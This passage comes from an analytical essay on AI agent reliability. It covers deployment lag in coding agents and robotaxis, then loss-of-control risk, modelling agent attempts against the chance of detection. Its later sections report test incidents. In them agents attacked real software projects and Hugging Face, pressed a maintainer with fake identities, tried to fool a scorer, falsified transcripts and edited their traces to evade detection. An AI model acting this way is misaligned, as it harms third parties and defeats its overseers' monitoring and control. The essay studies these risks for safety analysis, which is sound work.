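Only the cost of a missed error changes in the next table. The last column shows when it becomes cheaper to stop reviewing, which is when the failure rate 1 − p drops below c/(dL).

| Cost of a missed error | Reviewed use pays above | Unattended use pays above | Stopping review pays above |
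|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 16% | 20% | 37% |
| $500 | 62% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
| $50,000 | 99.3% | 99.96% | 99.994% |

If each error costs $500, a firm should start using the agent at 62% reliability and keep a person checking its work until reliability reaches 99.4%. Within that range, it is true both that companies are using AI for this job and that AI can't be trusted to do it unchecked. Rabanser and colleagues say that tools get a reliability "discount" when someone reviews their output, and the difference between the columns is one way to measure it.

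When an error costs ten times as much, a system needs one more nine of reliability before review can stop. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, a job whose errors cost a hundred times as much needs two more rounds of that work, or roughly two to four more years at the pace implied by Ord's calculation.

The model leaves out some things that matter in practice. Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because it is hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Some losses are also too large for a firm to average over many invoices.

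Robotaxis are an unfavourable case under this model. Checking a car's driving requires a person ready to brake within a second or so, and that person costs as much as a taxi driver. A robotaxi with a safety driver saves almost nothing, so the service makes little economic sense until the car can run without one. Driver-assistance systems use related technology but went on sale years earlier because the owner sits at the wheel and does the checking for free.

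Waymo found a cheaper kind of check, in which a car that is unsure can stop and ask remote staff for guidance. Karpathy says that companies have moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", though he adds that he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. The California figures show about four assisted stops per 100 rides, but nearly half of all miles had no passenger on board. If the stops were spread evenly over the miles, a passenger would experience about one every 50 rides. Paying someone to help once every 200 miles costs far less than paying someone to drive all 200. Remote help works only for problems the car notices, and the cars that entered construction zones apparently did not recognise in time that they needed it.

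### Why coding came first

Under this model, agents should spread first where work is easy to check and mistakes are easy to undo. Programming fits both conditions well. A compiler rejects some errors immediately, a test suite finds others, and most software teams already had a colleague review each change before AI arrived. If a bad change gets through, the team can usually restore the previous version.

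The AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust in 2026 is a particularly favourable case. In a port, the old program already defines what the new one should do, and its tests can expose many of an agent's mistakes before any user runs the code, so the agent doesn't have to be right the first time. But tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, so a port can still introduce new faults. Karpathy warns that the stakes in production software can be as high as in driving, since one mistake can leak millions of people's personal data.

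Outside programming, developers have mostly made agents usable by limiting what they do. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents that were in use or in pilot projects between April and November 2025. They found that 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. People checked the output of 74% of the agents, often alongside automated methods.

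These limits correspond to parts of the cost model. One team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems but can only write reports for engineers, so a mistake wastes their time but breaks nothing. Other teams run agents in an isolated copy of the system and apply automatic checks before any change goes live. About half of the surveyed agents serve a company's own employees, who can spot errors more easily than customers can. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set out the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

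Pan and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case where verification is quick. An agent that handles medical insurance approvals, by contrast, gets feedback only when a patient's approval is delayed or somebody loses money. Its developers can't easily measure d or L, so they keep a person involved.

Short runs also limit how far errors build up, because a person who checks every few steps can stop a mistake from affecting everything that follows.

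The survey gives a limited picture of the whole economy. Many participants came through the researchers' professional networks, all had an agent in use or close to it, and only 60 answered the question about steps. Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. Models have also improved a lot since November 2025, so typical runs may be longer now.

Even in programming, finished software doesn't increase in proportion to agents' output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. One possible reason is that most of the work behind a release consists of tasks other than writing code, such as review, testing, design and deciding what to build. If writing code took 36% of the effort, making it 2.8 times as fast and leaving everything else unchanged would produce 30% more releases. Unreliable code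 would also slow releases, because somebody has to find and fix the errors, but the two figures alone don't show how much of the gap this explains.

### Regulation, liability, habit and price

Deployment may also lag for reasons other than reliability. Firms have to connect agents to old software, satisfy regulators, settle who pays for mistakes, persuade people to change how they work and cover the cost of the system.

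When Pan and colleagues asked developers for their top priority, 38% named core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% named compliance and 3% governance. This is some evidence that reliability holds back deployment more than rules do, but developers see technical problems first, and a project that lawyers stopped at the planning stage wouldn't appear in the survey. Five of the 20 teams interviewed said that connecting to existing systems and meeting their security and compliance requirements had reduced what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

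Waymo's absence from California's freeways in November 2026 stemmed from poor reliability as well as regulation. The state acted because the cars kept entering construction zones. Waymo had also chosen to stop freeway service in May, and in November it stopped in places where no regulator had told it to. The regulator was therefore enforcing a reliability standard that the company itself accepted, at least in part. In Washington, D.C., regulation itself may be the cause of delay. Observer reports that Waymo expected to need more groundwork there before it could offer fully driverless rides, while in some other cities it could simply launch. The software was the same, so local rules probably explain much of that difference.

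Liability rules affect L in the cost model. If the law makes a firm pay for everything its agent does wrong, the firm will wait for a more reliable agent than if customers bear some of the loss. Two countries with different liability rules could therefore adopt the same agent years apart, even if both judge its reliability correctly. Clear rules could speed up adoption even if they made firms pay more, because a firm that can't estimate L may decide not to use the agent.

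Cost matters a lot for robotaxis. Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo's service was not yet economical, given the cost of operating and maintaining the cars and the capital invested in the whole system. Hubbard finds that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Even a perfectly safe robotaxi would spread slowly if it lost money on every ride. Habit also matters, though it is harder to measure. Karpathy mentions people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars, and expects other kinds of AI to meet similar resistance.

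### Is the lag getting shorter?

Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden jump in what models can do doesn't cause an equal jump in economic effects. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

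On this account, reliability is a problem at the product stage. In *New Paper*, Rabanser and colleagues place human, social and organisational obstacles after that stage. If they are right, even a perfectly reliable agent would take years to spread, because firms would still have to work out how to change their work to use it. If reliability were the only obstacle, adoption would be rapid as soon as an agent was reliable enough for a job.

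Patel put the opposing case to Karpathy. He argued that much of the work on self-driving went into teaching cars to perceive the world and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, and that language models already have much of that ability. Moving an AI system into a new kind of work might then be more like moving a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Copying software also costs little, while every additional robotaxi requires another car. Karpathy agreed that software is far easier to change and distribute than anything physical, but he wasn't convinced that the models generalise so well and thought they still had many gaps.

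Waymo's expansion supports part of Patel's argument. The company took five years to go from a public driverless service in Phoenix to operating in five cities in October 2025, and about one more year to reach 15. The later cities benefited from the earlier work. But freeways required a new kind of driving, and the company has had to withdraw from them twice. So the lag seems to shrink more when a system does a familiar job in a new place than when the job is new.

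The lag can also look shorter than it is because of which jobs firms choose first. They start with work where errors cost little and checking is easy, so very high reliability isn't needed. If observers measure the delay only for uses that have already spread, it will look short because jobs where an error costs $50,000 aren't in the figures yet.

Adoption figures are also a poor guide to why a firm does or doesn't use AI. A non-user may have found the agent unreliable, too expensive or legally risky, or may never have tried it. A firm that lets an agent run unattended and a firm that checks every line of its output both count as users, so the number of rides or users can grow quickly without any change in how much people trust the system to work unsupervised.

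Even when the limits on what a system may do change sharply, the effect on its use can be hard to determine. Hubbard finds that Waymo's weekly rides in California averaged 315,000 in June, fell to 288,000 over July and August, and rose to 357,000 in September. Waymo had stopped using freeways in May and returned to them gradually from the end of July, so the restriction may have driven away customers. But its cars were also off the freeways throughout June, when ridership was higher, so something else, such as weak summer demand, probably contributed to the drop.

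Better evidence would come from comparing firms that use the same agent for the same job under different conditions. If firms adopt the agent sooner when checking its work costs less, reliability is probably the main constraint. If firms with similar checking costs adopt it years apart because of their contracts, local laws or old software, Narayanan and Kapoor's later stages matter more. Researchers would need to record how often people review the agent's work, what the review costs, how many errors get through and when the firm stops reviewing.

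## Does loss-of-control risk depend on the best attempt or the typical one?

A firm can wait until an agent is reliable before giving it a job, but waiting doesn't protect against acts nobody asked for, since an agent may try something long before it is good at it. The risk that such attempts lead to loss of control depends on how many of them agents make, how often one succeeds, and how often somebody notices a failed attempt and stops the agent. The best attempt matters most if attempts are plentiful and failures have no consequences for the agent. Typical performance is the better guide if the agent needs a long run of successes or if one failure would expose it.

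### Many copies and many tries

Suppose an agent succeeds at a forbidden act, such as copying itself to an outside server, on 0.1% of its attempts. A tester who watches 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. But 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 have a 99% chance. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model at once could reach that many attempts quickly.

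Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure for harms that need only one success. An agent that fails 99.9% of the time could still leak a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model learned in training), and deleting the original wouldn't undo the leak.

The risk also depends on how often the agent makes an attempt. If one run in 10,000 includes an attempt and 1% of attempts succeed, there is one success per million runs on average. The first rate describes the agent's conduct and the second its capability, and researchers have to measure them separately.

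### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and users may then send it billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate from the small test what will happen on the larger scale. They first measure each query's elicitation probability, which is how often the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses can have a probability above zero. If the model answers n queries once each, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

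$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If every query had the same p, this would be the formula for pass@n. In practice a few queries often carry most of the risk, so the forecast depends on how bad the worst query gets as n grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n)=A\,n^{-b}$$

They fit A and b to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve. For example, the worst query in 100 might have a probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. The developer could make this forecast from 1,000 queries,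 even if the model had never shown the behaviour in an actual answer.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, and on other behaviour such as power-seeking actions. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their misuse settings, the forecast for the worst query was that close 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and this forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

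The method assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones, and 90,000 queries is far short of billions. The misuse tests also left out attackers who learn from each refusal. Agents are even harder to forecast because their earlier actions change the situations they face later. For ordinary queries, though, a developer no longer has to treat a clean test as evidence of zero risk.

### Long chains and shared weaknesses

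Lasting loss of control would take much more than one lucky break-in. An agent would have to find computers to run on, keep them running, and hide from people looking for it, perhaps for months. If it has a 99% chance of getting through each day without a fatal mistake, its chance of lasting a year is 2.6%. If the daily chance is 99.9%, its chance of lasting a year is 69%. This need for repeated success resembles pass^k, and it is why people who doubt the danger point to how often agents fail at ordinary work.

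Agents may still be likely to complete a long chain of steps if they can keep starting again. An agent that gets each of 50 steps right 90% of the time completes all 50 in only 0.5% of attempts, but 1,000 independent attempts would produce at least one complete chain 99% of the time. The sceptical argument therefore also depends on failures having consequences. They often do, because a failed break-in can leave traces that help defenders close the hole, which stops every other copy of the agent from using it.

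Copies of one model also share weaknesses, so their attempts aren't independent. Suppose a network has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the model can exploit. Each attempt succeeds 10% of the time if the flaw is there and always fails if it isn't. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts on the same network have only about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. But if the copies attack 1,000 different networks once each, and the flaws occur independently, the chance is 63% again.

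### Success before detection

A small model can combine these arguments. On each attempt, the agent succeeds with probability p, or somebody catches and stops it with probability d. Otherwise the attempt fails unnoticed and the agent tries again. Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p-d)^k\,p=\frac{p}{p+d}$$

| Chance that an attempt gets the agent caught (d) | Chance of success before that, with p = 1% | With p = 0.1% |
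|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% |

An agent with p = 1% would be useless to almost any firm. With d = 0.1%, it would still usually succeed eventually, and the process would take about 91 attempts on average. With d = 20%, it would ultimately fail 95% of the time, and the process would take about five attempts on average. Loss-of-control risk therefore depends on the best attempt when d is much smaller than p and on typical performance when d is much larger.

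The risk also depends on what the company does after it catches a copy. Suppose 100 copies try independently, with p = 1% and d = 20%. If catching one copy stops only that copy, the chance that at least one of the others succeeds is about 99%. If the company shuts down every copy after the first catch, before the next attempt, the chance that any copy succeeds stays at about 5%, however many copies there are.

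The model keeps p and d fixed, although agents can learn from failures and defenders can become more alert. A more capable agent may also be better at hiding, so p could rise as d falls. The model does not include time, so it can't represent an agent that finishes before anyone reads the alert. It also assumes that failed attempts are harmless and ends at the first success, so it doesn't cover whether an agent that escapes can avoid being contained again. Nobody has good estimates of p or d outside tests.

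### What tests of capability measured in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With ten runs each, that increase could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 runs.

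These results show peak capability. AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alert had no consequences for the model. AISI therefore measured p with d set to zero.

In December it reported on a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a failure rate of 22%, but success was clearly the typical result for both newer models under these conditions.

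The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models' cyber safeguards were off and that a setup error had placed them further inside the network than AISI intended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that there was again no human defence team. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run, somebody would need roughly $168,000 to make 1,000 attempts.

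### What agents did without instructions

AISI also found evidence about conduct by accident. In July 2026 it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in 10 of those runs took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but he refused.

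| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

This behavior was uncommon, and it occurred in a setting designed to reveal peak capability. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* therefore warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial AI. The nine Mythos 5 runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

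A follow-up by Anthropic suggests that a behavior can be rare overall but typical in a particular situation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript of the worst run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In Jones and colleagues' terms, that point was a query with a very high elicitation probability. The average over all runs depends mostly on how often agents reach such a point, which a test on ordinary tasks might never reveal.

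METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a cyber test in July for which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of the agents took part in the attack. Such behavior was rare for any one agent, but likely to appear among so many. A trial with 20 agents could easily have included none that would have joined the attack, and so few agents might not have found a way to exchange messages at all.

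However, joining was typical among agents already on the message board. Over 90% of the 533 agents active there in the hours before the attack quickly took part. Their decisions weren't independent, because the agents could read each other's messages. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and then a way to make the company's server reveal data, and hundreds of others built on its discovery. Although shared weaknesses can make copies fail together, communication can also spread one copy's success to the rest.

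Tests of GPT-6 Astra show how much a model's measured rate of misbehaviour depends on the situations testers choose. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found the opposite ranking in scenarios that resembled the earlier incidents. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates of completed attacks as 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

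Both findings can be true. OpenAI's is closer to typical conduct because it draws on the everyday work of a software company, while AISI's covers situations chosen because agents had misbehaved in them before. Astra may therefore cause less trouble per task and still be more dangerous in the rare cases that matter most. Both results come from simulations, and AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in one. That could raise or lower the measured rate, since a model might behave better when it recognises a test or worse when nothing seems real.

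### Failed attempts can still do damage

METR concludes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to understand the automated scorer for their test so that they could fool it. They had found no general way to do this by the end of the period METR examined, but they had run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator access to a system that OpenAI used to distribute software to its agents. They also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR studied, although only in small experiments.

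A mistake helped cause the attack. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as proof of a solved task, but they didn't submit them because they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day. If they had understood the test better, they would probably not have attacked Hugging Face.

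Ordinary failures can also do harm, like the unwanted database changes in Li and colleagues' test of business agents. An agent can delete the wrong files or leak a password whether or not it finishes its task, and neither requires a long chain of successes. High failure rates make such accidents more likely, even though they make lasting loss of control less likely.

Catching an agent doesn't always stop it. When somebody publicly challenged the Mythos 5 agent's code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI's staff spotted unusual network traffic on 28 July and contained the incident within an hour of the alert.

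### Why danger thresholds aim at an upper bound

Developers base their safety rules on what a model could do at its best. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached this level.

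The wording reflects how little a series of failures can prove, since testers have limited time and criminals may later find better prompts or build a better harness. Even a rare success can also be valuable for a long time. OpenAI reports that Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during a test of whether it could exploit known ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also found several new flaws, some in widely used software, although it failed most of the company's medium and hard challenges and all of the hardest ones. Average scores alone would understate how useful this model could be to a patient attacker.

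Unequal costs are another reason for caution. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the cost of releasing a dangerous model without extra precautions, and R the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is worthwhile if

$$q > \frac{R}{R+H}$$

If H is 99 times R, the threshold is 1%. A developer in that position should restrict even a model that is probably harmless, and "cannot rule out" is a reasonable trigger for restrictions.

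Critics can fairly object that this approach overstates ordinary risk, because it measures peak capability with the safeguards off, and customers can't buy a product in that state. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes this point about Zero Energy in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warning that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He still urges organisations to prepare, because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

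A harder problem is that no number of failed attempts can completely rule out a capability. Unless a developer states in advance what probability it would accept, the rule will eventually restrict every model, including ones that defenders could use to find and repair flaws. The inequality above shows what the developer would need to estimate, but any estimate of H would be largely guesswork.

Upper-bound tests also can't replace measurements of ordinary conduct. They help a developer decide how strong its safeguards need to be, but estimating how much harm agents will do requires knowing how often they misbehave with those safeguards in place. But ordinary conduct has to include what agents do when developers and testers use them. The agents in AISI's incident ran with their filters off because AISI wanted to measure their maximum capability, and they targeted real people.

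### Who draws which conclusion

People who focus on AI systems' best performance, and on how fast it is improving, tend to call for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that AI across the industry was starting to help build its successors. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. A paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers the same month cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. These arguments assume that the trends will continue, but not that today's agents are dependable. The estimates of reliability at 99% and above are especially uncertain.

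Narayanan and Kapoor draw a more reassuring conclusion from typical performance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people won't let a system make consequential decisions until it has worked reliably in less important jobs. A system that badly misreads its instructions would fail in those jobs first. They favour familiar protections such as monitoring, limited permissions and designs that fail safely.

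The July incidents support part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. The maintainer's review and AISI's network monitoring, both fairly ordinary protections, limited the damage. But the agents hadn't earned trust through a record of reliable work. They were still in testing, and they reached outside targets through access their operators had given them to download software. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works better for decisions that firms delegate on purpose than for access that agents get by accident.

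Marcus thinks current AI systems are too unreliable to be close to general intelligence, but he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. He has also argued that AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to cause serious harm, and what happened at Hugging Face fits that view well.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is much less worried. In 2024 he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." He has argued that if each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as answers get longer. This formula leaves out agents' ability to correct their mistakes, so it is weak grounds for reassurance. LeCun also argues that language models lack an adequate understanding of the physical world, and that argument doesn't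 depend on the formula.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, takes a position between these. It concluded in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously, and it noted that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. The report came out before Mythos Preview, Astra and the July incidents. Those incidents show agents breaking rules and breaking into systems, but not keeping themselves beyond human control for long, so the report's conclusion may still hold, though by a smaller margin.

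### How much warning would a first success give?

If a harm requires only one success, the first success comes too late to be a warning, but if it requires reliable success, people may have some time to prepare after the first one. On software tasks, AI systems have recently taken roughly eight to fourteen months to go from 50% to 80% success. People can use that time only if someone is running the right test when the first success happens.

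Nobody observed an interval on Zero Energy, because Sol never solved it and both Astra models solved it in every completed run. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so the capability was already about three months old when AISI published the result in December. AISI might have seen an interval if it had tested versions of the model from partway through its training. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that results can change noticeably without the release of a new model.

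Partial progress can give earlier warning. On The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 of the 32 steps without finishing, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Anyone tracking the number of steps completed could anticipate the first complete attack, while the success rate stayed at zero until it happened.

Failed attempts outside planned tests also give warning if people notice them. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and d of failing and being caught, and catching one agent doesn't stop the others from trying. The average number of catches before the first success is d/p. With p = 1% and d = 20%, people would catch 20 attempts on average before one succeeded. With d = 0.1%, there would be a 91% chance that they caught none before the first success. Better monitoring therefore prevents some successes and gives more warning of the rest.

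Those warnings help other organisations only if somebody reports them. In October 2026, three American agencies published voluntary guidance that defines "control incidents" as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing them. Eurasia Review argues for a common international format for reporting these incidents, including near misses. The Hugging Face attack had such precursors. METR notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so prompt reporting could have given about two months' notice.
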